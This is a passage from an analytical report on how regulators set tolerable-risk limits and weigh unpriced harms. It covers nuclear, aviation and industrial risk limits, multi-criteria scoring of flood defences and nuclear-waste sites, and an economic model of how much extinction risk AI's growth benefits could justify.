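Extinction complicates discounting because it may happen soon, but the loss continues for as long as humanity would otherwise have survived. If each future year has the same value, an endless future is worth 100 years of current wellbeing at a 1% discount rate and 33 years at 3%. An analyst who counts future generations would value preventing extinction next year three times as highly at 1% as at 3%. One who counts only the deaths of people alive today, at a fixed value per statistical life, would get almost the same result at both rates.

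## Numerical limits on tolerable risk in nuclear power, aviation and industry

Regulators of aircraft, reactors and chemical plants usually set a tolerability limit, a maximum probability of death or disaster, and require whoever wants to operate the plant or sell the aircraft to show that its risk is lower. Unlike cost-benefit analysis, this doesn't require an estimate of what each project is worth. As with the 1-in-200 rule for dams, regulators consider benefits only when they choose the limit.

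| Activity | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US airliners | Any one type of failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear plants | Death of a given member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| US nuclear reactors | Severe damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| US nuclear reactors | Large release of radioactive material | 1 in a million per reactor-year |
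| US space launches | Expected deaths and serious injuries among the public | 1 in 10,000 per launch |
| UK major industrial sites | Accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 a year |

The aviation limit, which Koessler and colleagues quote from 1988 guidance, applies to each type of failure separately. Regulators derived it from accident records. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million flight-hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has around 100 possible faults that could destroy it and divided this rate equally among them, which gives a limit of one per billion flight-hours for each fault. An aircraft that only just met the limit for all 100 faults and flew 3,000 hours a year would have a 1-in-3,300 chance each year of crashing because of one of them.

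Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* gives the two American reactor figures, along with a French limit for reactor failure that is ten times stricter. It describes the American figures as requirements, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses them as benchmarks. Under the NRC's formal safety goals, from 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of accidental death from all other causes, and the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. These goals work out to about 1 in 2 million a year for accidents and 1 in 500,000 a year for cancer.

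The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rockets, sets the launch limit. Until 2016 it allowed 30 expected casualties per million launches from each of three hazards, which were debris, toxic gas and blast. It then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 per million for all three combined. The total rose only from 90 to 100, but a launch whose danger came almost entirely from debris could now carry more than three times as much risk as before.

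### One person's risk and everyone's

Individual risk is the chance that a particular person, such as a plant's nearest neighbour, dies in a given year. Societal risk is the chance that an accident kills many people at once. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of releasing a gas cloud that kills everyone within a mile. Each resident's risk is 1 in 100,000 whether five people live there or 5,000, so both places would meet or fail the same limit on individual risk.

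The FAA's rule limits the expected number of casualties, which depends on how many people are exposed. But that number is the same for a 1-in-10,000 chance of one casualty and a 1-in-10-million chance of 1,000. A regulator who wants to treat these differently needs a limit for each size of accident.

Engineers show such limits on a frequency-number curve, or FN-curve. The number of deaths, N, runs along the bottom of the graph, and the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N people or more runs up the side. Both scales go up in multiples of ten. A plant's curve falls from left to right, because accidents that kill at least 100 people cannot be more frequent than accidents that kill at least ten. The regulator draws a straight line across the graph, and the plant's curve must stay below it everywhere. The line's formula is

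F = k / N^a

where F is the highest frequency allowed, k sets the height of the line and −a is its slope. It has the same form as the fat-tailed curve for death tolls, except that the regulator chooses the exponent.

Britain's general safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, fixed one point on the line. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE proposed that an accident killing 50 people or more at a single industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The slope determines what that implies for larger accidents:

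| Accident kills at least | Limit with slope −1 | Limit with slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 500 people | 1 in 50,000 a year | 1 in 500,000 a year |
| 5,000 people | 1 in 500,000 a year | 1 in 50 million a year |

With a slope of −1, an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. A site exactly on the line would then expect as many deaths from accidents that kill 10 to 100 people as from accidents that kill 100 to 1,000, about 0.023 a year from each group. This slope therefore adds no extra penalty for large disasters. With a slope of −2, the larger group is allowed only a tenth as many expected deaths as the smaller one. TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* notes that a steep slope favours plant designs that cannot kill many people at once.

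Regulators disagree about the slope and height of the line. The Netherlands long used a slope of −2 and a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for ten deaths or more. At 50 deaths, this gives a limit of 1 in 2.5 million a year, 500 times stricter than HSE's. Britain's nuclear regulator applies a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year to accidents that kill 100 or more people, ten times stricter than HSE's line with a slope of −1.

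HSE's guidance on large disasters has been inconsistent. Its *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance for sites with major accident hazards, tells inspectors to take account of "large numbers of people being killed in one go" when they judge whether a precaution is worth its cost. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, assumes a slope of −1 and favors counting expected deaths without an explicit penalty for scale, because research had cast doubt on adding one. The plain count seems the better default. Five hundred deaths in one town may do more damage than 500 scattered ones, by overwhelming hospitals or emptying the town, but an analyst can estimate those losses separately, whereas a steeper slope includes a guess about them without stating it.

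The line gives little guidance about global disasters. Extending it to an accident that kills a billion people gives a limit of 1 in 100 billion a year if the slope is −1, or 1 in 2 billion billion a year if it is −2. Nobody could show that an activity met either limit. HSE warned that its criterion might not be valid even for a burst dam.

### The middle zone

HSE sorts risks into three zones. Risks in the top zone are unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. This zone starts at a 1-in-1,000 chance of death a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. In the bottom zone, below 1 in a million a year, HSE usually requires no further reduction. By comparison, HSE puts the average person's annual chance of dying from any cause at about 1 in 100, averaged over a lifetime.

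Most of the regulator's work concerns the zone in between, because few activities come near the upper limit. HSE acknowledges that its upper limits seldom decide a case. In 1999–2000, the yearly death rate was 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and related work and 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying, both less than a tenth of the limit for workers.

In the middle zone, operators must keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE expects them to follow established good practice first, whatever their risk estimates show. They must then adopt any further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The test goes back to a 1949 court case, Edwards v National Coal Board, about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed.

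Applying this test with numbers requires a monetary value for preventing a death. Suppose a gas terminal could install an extra shut-off valve for £1 million, and the valve would prevent 0.1 expected deaths over its working life. HSE's withdrawn guidance used a value of about £1.65 million per prevented death in 2008, so the valve's benefit is £165,000 and its cost is about six times as much. The valve would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under the guidance, whether the terminal must install it depends on how much risk the neighbours already face. Near the bottom of the middle zone, the required spending is limited to about the value of the benefit, but near the top it may be several times that. HSE mentions a suggested maximum ratio of ten but does not settle how the ratio should rise between the bottom and the top. The terminal might therefore have to buy the valve if the neighbours'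 risk is near the upper limit.

The tradeoff weight on a death thus runs from £1.65 million to as much as £16.5 million, depending on the risk that people already bear. The higher weight protects those who face the most risk and leaves a margin for risk estimates that are too low. If money is limited, it also leads to more deaths overall, because spending £16.5 million at the top of the zone may prevent one death when the same sum could prevent ten at the bottom.

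### A price per unit of radiation

The NRC values avoiding one person-rem of radiation dose at $7,300 in 2025 dollars, with a range of $4,300 to $10,700, according to its *Regulatory Analysis*. A person-rem is one rem received by one person, or a tenth of a rem received by each of ten people. The average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from natural and medical sources. The agency gets the $7,300 figure by multiplying the value of a statistical life, $12.6 million, by the EPA's estimate of the chance that one rem causes a fatal cancer, 5.8 in 10,000. At that figure, a shield that spares 100 workers 0.2 rem each avoids 20 person-rem and would be worth up to $146,000.

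The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) valued each person-rem of averted radiation dose at $1,000 until 1995, when it doubled the figure. NRC (2022) raised it to $5,200, using a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $9.0 million in 2014 dollars. That VSL is lower than the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million partly because the NRC assumes that the VSL rises only half as fast as incomes.

Nuclear operators in the United States have long had to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), a rule that resembles the British one. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider ALARA and the linear no-threshold model, the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is completely safe. The proposed rule, which the NRC published on July 15, 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026), would delete ALARA but keep the linear model (American Institute of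 Physics, AIP). The Department of Energy had already dropped ALARA for the reactors it oversees, and the NRC was aiming to issue its final rules in November 2026 (AIP).

The NRC argues that ALARA is too subjective and invites inconsistent enforcement. It proposes replacing ALARA with a "graded approach", with more protective measures as doses approach the legal limits. Fortune (2026) points out that the dose limits would not change, although the proposal would let some workers exceed certain annual limits if their doses over several years stayed within limits.

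The legal limits alone give weak protection. A worker may receive up to 5 rem a year, and by the EPA's estimate that dose carries about a 1 in 350 chance of fatal cancer, nearly three times the highest risk that HSE tolerates for workers. Most workers receive far less, partly because of ALARA. The effect of the change therefore depends on how much the graded approach requires at low doses. In August, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) still described the change as a proposal.

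Holland & Knight explain that operators could still compare a measure's cost with the radiation dose it avoids under the proposal, whose example uses $5,200 per person-rem. A measure that costs $6,000 per person-rem would fail at that price but pass at the NRC's current $7,300.

The NRC expects the rule to save industry and regulators about $10.5 million a year. Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on NRC Radiation Framework* (2026) objects that the draft analysis treats higher exposure as a benefit and never calculates it. At the NRC's value of $7,300 per person-rem, the savings would offset up to about 1,400 additional person-rem a year, or 0.8 expected cancer deaths. If the NRC published an estimate of the added dose, the public could see whether it exceeds that amount.

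### Where the numbers came from

In the 1960s, nuclear engineers divided accidents into "credible" ones, which a plant had to withstand, and "incredible" ones, which they ignored. In *Siting Criteria* (1967), F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed instead plotting the frequency of every accident against the radioactive iodine it would release. He drew a limit line with a slope of −1.5 over most of its length, which made it stricter for large releases than a limit based on expected harm alone.

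Two years later, the American engineer Chauncey Starr asked in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* how much risk society already accepted. He compared death rates per hour of exposure with the monetary value of the benefits, and concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater in activities they choose, such as skiing, than in those imposed on them, such as electricity supply. He also found that accepted risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit. The fire-safety engineer Rasbash later studied fire death statistics in a similar way and found signs of aversion to catastrophe.

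This reasoning assumes that people find the risks they put up with acceptable, but they may not know about a risk or may be unable to avoid it. Americans surveyed by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues in 1978 thought that many familiar activities should be safer. Comparisons with everyday risks still shaped the limits. When the NRC revised its dose limits in 1991, it aimed to make radiation workers' risk of fatal cancer roughly equal to the risk of death in other industries.

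British limits also came out of public inquiries. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the Sizewell B nuclear plant inquiry, recommended that the government publish its thinking on tolerable risk. HSE did so in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, although many experts believed that most people could not or did not want to understand such figures. The 50-death criterion comes from Canvey Island, a community on the Thames surrounded by refineries and fuel stores. After improvements to the sites, ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable, and HSE used that judgement to set the limit line on the FN-curve.

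### Probabilities that nobody can check

A numerical limit is only as useful as the risk estimate that an operator compares with it. One aircraft would have to fly for 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours, so no test can demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in a billion per hour. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of individual systems. If two independent systems each have a 1-in-32,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is about 1 in a billion.

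The calculation is invalid if the failures are not independent. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami knocked out the backup generators of several reactors. Analysts can also apply the wrong limit. Boeing judged that a malfunction in the 737 MAX's automatic stabiliser control would be less than catastrophic because it expected pilots to correct it quickly, so it did not apply the 1-in-a-billion limit. Two crashes involving this malfunction, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

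The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have suffered severe core damage, one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is a rate of 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year, or 1 in 6,700 if Fukushima counts once, and both are above the American benchmark of 1 in 10,000. Because the accidents were few and involved older designs, these rates don't prove that any particular plant exceeds the benchmark, but they do suggest that operators' risk estimates need a wide margin.

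HSE lists related problems with using past accidents to estimate risk, such as a sample that is too small or a period so long that the technology has changed. To address them, it requires good practice regardless of the estimate. New technologies lack both a long accident record and much settled practice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes attempts to adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation to AI, where they would have this weakness in a severe form.

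### Many sites, each under its limit

Most limits apply to one plant, launch or type of fault, and nobody limits the total risk across them. Britain has about 1,400 industrial sites with major accident hazards. If each sat exactly at HSE's limit, a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident with 50 or more deaths, the country should expect one such accident every three and a half years. Most sites are well below the limit, but HSE has estimated that about 50 exceed it. The withdrawn guidance said that HSE would not force operators to reduce a risk that was purely societal, so even the limit for a single site was partly advisory.

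Growth also raises the total risk, even if each launch is as safe as before. If every launch is at the FAA's limit, 20 launches a year bring 0.002 expected casualties and 200 bring 0.02. A regulator could instead cap the national total and divide it among operators, much as aviation regulators divided the risk among 100 faults. It would then have to decide who gets a share, and a newcomer could argue that earlier operators had used up the allowance.

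### Benefits out of sight

Because the limit doesn't account for a project's benefits, it can block an activity that saves lives. Suppose a nuclear plant has a 1-in-5,000 yearly chance of an accident that would eventually kill 10,000 people. That chance is twice the American benchmark for core damage, and the expected toll is two deaths a year. Closing the plant might mean burning coal to replace its roughly 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Markandya and Wilkinson's *Electricity Generation and Health* (2007) estimated that air pollution from coal power in Europe causes about 25 deaths per billion kilowatt-hours. At that rate, the replacement coal would kill about 200 people a year. HSE's exception for special cases could allow the plant to stay open, but only if someone compared the deaths from each option, which the limit was meant to make unnecessary.

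Costs already influence where regulators put the limits. HSE advises against most new housing near a hazardous plant if a resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year, a tenth of its general upper limit for the public. HSE's reason is that refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs much less than making an existing plant safer for the people already living beside it.

Public anger can also lead regulators to act on risks that fall within numerical limits. In the late 1990s, gas in the home killed an average of about 1 in 1.5 million people a year, low enough to count as broadly acceptable. HSE still took enforcement action, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants, many of them young, at risk. The population average was a poor measure of a risk that those landlords could easily have removed.

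## Scoring and weighting without dollar values

A tolerability limit leaves benefits out of each decision, and cost-benefit analysis needs a price for every effect it counts. Officials sometimes cannot or will not price an effect. The EPA, for example, now declines to price deaths from two air pollutants. Multi-criteria analysis is the usual alternative for officials in this position who still want to count benefits. Analysts score each option on several criteria, weight each criterion and add up the weighted scores. The scores have no units, so deaths, jobs and scenery can all go into one total.

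### A flood plan, step by step

Suppose a government has three plans to protect a coastal town from floods over the next 50 years. It cares about deaths, cost and a nearby wetland.

| Plan | Expected deaths | Cost | Wetland lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea wall | 20 | $1.4 billion | 500 hectares |
| Flood gates | 50 | $1.0 billion | 100 hectares |
| Warnings and shelters | 120 | $0.4 billion | None |

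These steps follow the UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a short guide for officials. On each criterion, the best plan scores 100, the worst scores 0, and the rest score in proportion. The wall prevents 100 more deaths than the warnings and the gates prevent 70 more, so the gates score 70 for deaths.

Next come the weights. Officials ask how much it matters to move from the worst plan to the best on each criterion, and the answer is the criterion's swing weight. They pick the swing that matters most, give it a round number (usually 100, though any number works) and rate the others against it. Suppose they give 60 to saving $1 billion, 40 to avoiding 100 deaths and 20 to saving 500 hectares of wetland. Multiplying each score by its weight, dividing by 100 and adding gives the totals, out of a possible 120:

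| Plan | Deaths (weight 40) | Cost (weight 60) | Wetland (weight 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea wall | 100 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Flood gates | 70 | 40 | 80 | 68 |
| Warnings and shelters | 0 | 100 | 100 | 80 |

The warning system ranks first. As a last step, the officials run a sensitivity test, changing scores and weights to see whether a different option comes out on top. The gates overtake the warning system once the weight on deaths rises above 57, so the ranking is not settled if anyone in the room wanted a weight of 60.

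### The price inside the weights

A weight of 40 for avoiding 100 deaths is 0.4 points per death. A weight of 60 for saving $1 billion is 0.06 points per million dollars. Dividing the first rate by the second shows that the officials value avoiding one death at about $6.7 million, although none of them named a price. By the same arithmetic, they value the 500 hectares at $333 million.

The turning point in the sensitivity test corresponds to a value of about $9.5 million per death. The US Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million would correspond to a weight of 85, at which the gates rank first by a wide margin. Officials who chose the warning system with these weights would be contradicting the department's figure, perhaps without noticing.

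A weight also can't be interpreted without the range it covers. Suppose someone adds a fourth plan that matches the warning system on cost and wetland but would result in 1,020 deaths. Nobody would choose it, but it stretches the range of deaths from 100 to 1,000. If the officials keep the weight at 40 because deaths are "just as important as before", the price of a death falls to $667,000, and the warning system's lead over the gates grows from 12 points to 37. To keep the price the same, they would have to raise the weight to 400.

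The UK government guide illustrates this with a family buying a car. Safety may matter most to them, but if every car they are considering is about equally safe, safety should get a low weight because it doesn't help them choose.

For this reason, *A Methodology for Aiding Repository Siting Decisions* (US Department of Energy, 1985) advises against the simplest way of setting weights, asking people to divide 100 points among their objectives by importance. It prefers to look for pairs of outcomes that people consider equally good. In the flood example, an analyst would ask how much more a plan could cost and still be worthwhile if it prevented 100 more deaths. Someone who answers $1 billion has valued preventing each death at $10 million and should give the two criteria equal weights. This more careful method therefore requires people to trade money against lives, which scoring seemed to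 avoid.

The scores need not rise in a straight line. In a later analysis, the department tested a scale on which an even chance of 0 or 350 deaths is as bad as 250 certain deaths. On this scale, the first 250 deaths count as much as the next 100, so each of those 100 has 2.5 times the weight of each earlier one. An analyst who thinks large disasters deserve extra weight can build that weight into the scale, where others can see it.

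Adding up scores is valid only if the value of doing well on one criterion doesn't depend on the results for the others. That assumption is reasonable for wetlands and construction costs, but it fails for extinction, because money saved is worth nothing if nobody is left to spend it. The error from adding scores anyway is tiny when the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000, but large when it is 1 in 3.

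### Five sites for nuclear waste

The Department of Energy (DOE) used the method in 1986 to help choose where to bury America's most radioactive waste. It had nominated five sites and had to recommend three to the president for detailed study, at more than $500 million each. Reviewers had criticised the simple ranking methods in its December 1984 drafts, so the DOE ordered a more formal analysis, which Merkhofer and Keeney (1987) describe in *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites*.

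For the period before the repository is sealed, DOE (1986) estimated deaths among workers and the public, damage to the environment and local communities, and costs. It converted everything to dollars using the judgements of the department's managers and staff instead of wage studies. It explicitly valued a worker's death at $1 million and the death of a member of the public at $4 million.

| Site | Rock | Expected deaths | All effects except cost, in $ millions | Cost, in $ millions | Total |
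|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | Tuff | 40 | 154 | 8,900 | 9,054 |
| Richton Dome, Mississippi | Salt | 39 | 203 | 9,970 | 10,173 |
| Deaf Smith County, Texas | Salt | 43 | 193 | 10,620 | 10,813 |
| Davis Canyon, Utah | Salt | 44 | 300 | 11,640 | 11,940 |
| Hanford, Washington | Basalt | 72 | 142 | 14,350 | 14,492 |

Cost made up at least 97% of every total. The ranking stayed the same when the analysts multiplied the price of a death by 5 and then by 25. On these figures, the price would have to be about 60 times higher before Richton Dome ranked above Yucca Mountain.

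Safety after the site is sealed hardly affected the ranking, although the department's own rules treated it as the most important factor. As with safety in the car example, the options barely differed on it, and all five sites scored between 99.76 and 99.99 out of 100. Hanford had the highest expected leakage over 10,000 years, at only 0.2% of the legal limit.

On May 28, 1986, Energy Secretary Herrington announced that the president had approved Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith County and Hanford, according to ExchangeMonitor's *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository* (1986). The department had favoured the same three sites in 1984, before the new analysis ranked them first, third and last.

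DOE's *Recommendation by the Secretary of Energy of Candidate Sites for Site Characterization* (1986) explains the choice partly by rock type. The law asked for sites in different kinds of rock where practicable, in case one kind proved unsuitable. Only Hanford had basalt and only Yucca Mountain had tuff, so any shortlist with three kinds of rock had to include both, whatever their scores. This is a good reason, and scoring sites individually cannot capture it, because variety is a property of the whole shortlist. But rock variety doesn't explain why the department chose Deaf Smith County over Richton Dome, since both were salt. The department called the two sites comparable and chose Deaf Smith County, whose rank varied less when the department combined the criteria in different ways.

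The department also argued that cost should count for little, because its siting rules ranked cost among the least important considerations. Hanford came first when cost was excluded, but it was only $61 million better than Richton Dome on everything else and cost $4.4 billion more. To prefer Hanford, someone would have to count a dollar of cost as at most about 1.4 cents. Hanford also had the most expected deaths, and its lead without cost came from milder effects on the environment and nearby communities. The siting rules ranked considerations by importance without mentioning ranges, which is close to the practice the department had warned against a year earlier.

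The department had a fair reply. It was choosing sites to study, and studying Hanford would cost about as much as studying the others. The extra billions would matter only if it later decided to build there, and by then it would have better estimates.

Reviewers from the National Academy of Sciences thought the method depended so heavily on cost that it was more useful for explaining a decision than for making one. A later critique, *Analysis of MUA Decision Methodology*, also found that construction cost drove the result. In 1987 Congress told the department to study only Yucca Mountain, which had ranked first in the analysis, but the United States still has no repository for this waste.

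### Burying or storing Britain's waste

Britain's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) used scoring to decide what to do with the waste before anyone discussed where to put it. The government set up the committee in 2003 to restart a stalled policy process (Morton, Airoldi and Phillips, *Nuclear Risk Management on Stage*, 2009). According to CoRWM's *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006), specialists scored 14 options on 27 detailed criteria. The committee members then set the swing weights in public, after hearing from citizens' panels, interest groups, schools and several thousand discussion-group participants.

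Public safety over the first 300 years and security against theft and attack each got 23.3% of the weight. Flexibility and the burden on future generations each got 16%, and five other groups of criteria shared the rest. The discussion groups had ranked the environment first, but the committee weighted it sixth. This may be partly because the groups judged how important the environment was, while the committee judged how much the options differed in their effects on it.

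Burial deep underground scored higher than long-term storage for most kinds of waste. The committee then tried weights and scores that reflected the most critical views among environmental groups. For high-level waste, burial still came first, but only just ahead of underground stores near the existing sites. For uranium, small changes in the weights were enough to put storage first.

The weighted total left out two of the committee's own criteria. One was cost, which was very uncertain and differed less between options than members had expected. When they tested it separately, with the highest estimates for burial and the lowest for storage, burial stayed ahead. The other was safety after 300 years. Nobody could claim that a store would last longer than that, so the committee compared all the options over 300 years and judged the long-term safety of burial separately. The scoring therefore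 omitted the worst that could happen under burial, a leak thousands of years from now, which is also the main fear about it. The committee openly acknowledged this. Members also compared the options as a whole, without scores, and most again preferred burial.

The criteria also overlapped. "Burden on future generations" included the radiation doses, environmental damage and costs that later people would bear, all of which were also counted elsewhere in the list. This double counting favoured burial, which specialists thought would leave less for later generations to do. But it doesn't explain the result, because burial still won when the committee halved the weight on that group of criteria.

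Ministers accepted the recommendation in October 2006 (IEMA 2006), and CoRWM confirmed its view in 2018. Dietz and Morton (2009), in *Strategic appraisal of environmental risks*, judged the exercise fit for purpose but thought explicit probabilities would have improved it. Morton had helped run the scoring. A score can hide how likely a bad outcome is, and for rare disasters that likelihood matters more than almost anything else in the analysis.

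### Drug regulators

Drug regulators routinely weigh benefits against deaths and rarely put a dollar value on either. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its reviewers fill in a standard table that covers the severity of the disease, the existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how doctors could manage them. For each row, reviewers record the evidence, its uncertainties, and their conclusions. They don't have to give any row a numerical weight.

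The European Medicines Agency tested fully scored models in a research project that began in 2009, with help from Lawrence Phillips, who also guided the British committee's weighting. For routine use it chose a simpler "effects table", which lists the size of each good and bad effect beside the result for the comparison group. Its committee then decides by judgement. This works reasonably well when a drug is clearly good or clearly bad, but in a close case an outsider cannot tell how many extra strokes the committee accepted for each heart attack prevented.

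Patients can supply that rate. In January 2015 the FDA approved an implant that reduces appetite, although its trial had missed the main target for weight loss. The decision was based partly on a survey in which people with obesity chose between hypothetical devices with different benefits and risks. Researchers can use such choices to calculate the highest risk of death people would accept for a given weight loss, which is a tradeoff weight without dollar values. The method suits medicine because the patient who gets the benefit also takes the risk, which is not true of people living near a nuclear dump.

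### What the Green Book allows

British officials may use scoring only to narrow a long list of options. HM Treasury calls the version with swing weights "multi-criteria decision analysis" and allows it at that stage for complex technical trade-offs if an expert facilitator helps. It recommends against simple "weighting and scoring", in which people assign weights without considering how much the options differ on each criterion, because it "lacks an objective basis". Once officials have a shortlist, usually of about five options, they must use cost-benefit analysis, or cost-effectiveness analysis if nobody can price the main benefit.

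The Treasury has sound reasons for restricting swing weights, but its rule doesn't remove the need to value benefits that nobody can price. In June 2026, HM Treasury reminded departments that a project whose measured benefits are smaller than its costs may still be good value if it has large benefits of this kind. Somebody must then decide how much those benefits are worth, at the stage where the rules exclude swing weights. Officials can at least report a switching value, which here is how much the unpriced benefits would have to be worth to cover the gap between measured benefits and costs.

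### Are the weights arbitrary?

In *Multi-Criteria Analysis*, the Australian economists Dobes and Bennett (2009) call the method flawed in principle and open to abuse by special-interest groups. In *Multicriteria Analysis and the Emperor's new clothes*, they add that agencies rarely let anyone review the analyses they produce.

Critics are right that weights from a vote on importance are arbitrary. The charge is less convincing against swing weights, which have a meaning people can discuss, though they still depend on who sets them. Dollar values from wage studies start from the choices of many thousands of workers, while the nuclear waste prices came from one department's managers and staff. But the estimates in the 26 studies behind the EPA's value of a life differ by a factor of more than 20, so economists also have to use judgement.

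Manipulation is a danger because it can look like ordinary analysis. An analyst can include a hopeless option, like the fourth flood plan, or split a concern into several criteria. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt showed in 1988 that people tend to give a concern more weight in total when it is split. Publishing the figures is the best defence. DOE printed every price and every site total, so anyone can work out that the case for Hanford depended on counting a dollar as 1.4 cents.

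Economists also object that a ranking cannot show whether any option is worth having. The warning system's 80 points make it the best of three plans, but all three might be worse than leaving the town as it is. Analysts can partly fix this by scoring "do nothing" as an option. If cost is one of the criteria, they can also use the hidden prices to convert the totals into net benefits, but then they have done a cost-benefit analysis with prices they set themselves.

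*MCDA for Complex Public Decisions* defends scoring on the grounds that it brings structure to problems that people would otherwise compare only politically or by intuition. For many decisions, those are the right alternatives to judge scoring against. A published table of scores and weights is a clear improvement on a short debate followed by a vote, but it adds little if ministers would have used cost-benefit analysis anyway.

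### Rules that no benefit can override

In a weighted sum, a good enough result on one criterion can make up for a terrible result on another. Decision analysts call such methods compensatory. In the flood example, the winning plan scored 0 on the deaths criterion but won because it was cheap and spared the wetland. Many people reject this kind of trade for catastrophes, and non-compensatory methods rule it out.

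The simplest of these is a minimum standard. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* suggests setting minimums and eliminating options that miss them before scoring. Similarly, the Green Book requires officials to drop any option that fails a "critical success factor". If the town's limit were 100 expected deaths, the warning system would be eliminated, and the gates would rank above the wall under the original weights.

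A stricter approach ranks the criteria and uses each one only to break ties on those above it. With deaths at the top, the sea wall ranks first, and it still would if it cost $400 billion or saved only one more life than the gates instead of 30. If avoiding catastrophe came first, this rule would reject a cure for cancer to avoid an extra one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster, so hardly anyone could follow it consistently.

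Outranking methods, such as the French ELECTRE family, compare options in pairs. One option outranks another if criteria with enough of the total weight favour it and it isn't so much worse on any criterion that a veto applies. Suppose the town requires 60% of the weight and vetoes any plan that allows at least 50 more deaths than its rival. The gates outrank the wall because they are better on cost and wetland, which have two-thirds of the weight, and allow only 30 more deaths. The warnings are better than the gates on the same two criteria but allow 70 more deaths, so the veto applies. The gates don't outrank the warnings either, because they are better only on deaths, which have a third of the weight. This eliminates the wall and leaves the officials to choose between the other two. The Government Analysis Function points out that outranking gives only an order of preference, with no measure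 of benefit to compare with cost, so it cannot show value for money.

A veto on catastrophic risk needs a probability threshold, because almost any large project has some chance of contributing to a disaster. With a threshold of, say, 1 in 10,000, the veto becomes a tolerability limit, and an option just below it goes on to be scored while one just above it is excluded. If the estimates for an option range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the result depends on whether the rule applies to the middle or the top of that range, so the rule has to specify which.

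Sometimes every option fails, including doing nothing. If a competitor is about to release a dangerous model, a company's limit on catastrophic risk may rule out both releasing its own model and holding it back, just as maximin could not choose between them. The Green Book requires officials to keep "business as usual" on the shortlist as a baseline for comparison, even if it fails the critical success factors. A veto can't choose among options that all fail, so the decision-maker has to go back to weighing how much worse one failure is than another.

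## How much AI risk could the benefits justify?

A veto on catastrophic risk ignores the size of the benefits, which could be very large for advanced AI. A few economists and philosophers have tried to calculate the highest chance of human extinction that those benefits could justify. Their answers run from about 1 in 90,000 to 97%. Most of that spread comes from assumptions about people, such as how much extra income improves a life and whether future generations count, and little comes from disagreement about AI.

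### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, began with a simple case. (A journal published the final version, *The AI Dilemma*, in 2024.) Suppose AI raises consumption per person by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. People can switch the AI off whenever they like and keep the riches they have gained. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as

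h × w ≤ g

Here h is the chance of extinction that year, g is the growth rate, and w is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Extinction would destroy all future years and growth would enrich them, so the number of people and the length of the future cancel out.

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, which is a $10 million value of a statistical life spread over 40 years. Consumption is about $40,000 a year, so w, the ratio of the two, is about 6. If the annual hazard h is 1%, h × w is 6% and people should run the AI. If h is 2%, h × w is 12% and they should never switch it on. The break-even hazard is 1.7% a year, where h × w is about 10%. Jones calls the 1% and 2% "completely made up", so the useful result is that a small difference in the hazard separates running the AI for decades from not using it at all.

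How long to run it depends on how w changes as people get richer, which depends on η, the curvature of utility. If death has a utility of 0 and average American consumption today is 1, then with η = 2 a year of life has a utility of 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. That is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles and 6.9 if it rises tenfold. Utility never exceeds 7, so even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better than the average American's life now. With logarithmic utility (η = 1), each doubling of consumption adds 0.69, without limit.

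As people get richer, they have more to lose and less to gain from further growth, until h × w reaches g and they should stop. With h at 1%, Jones gets these results:

| η | Years of use | Final consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

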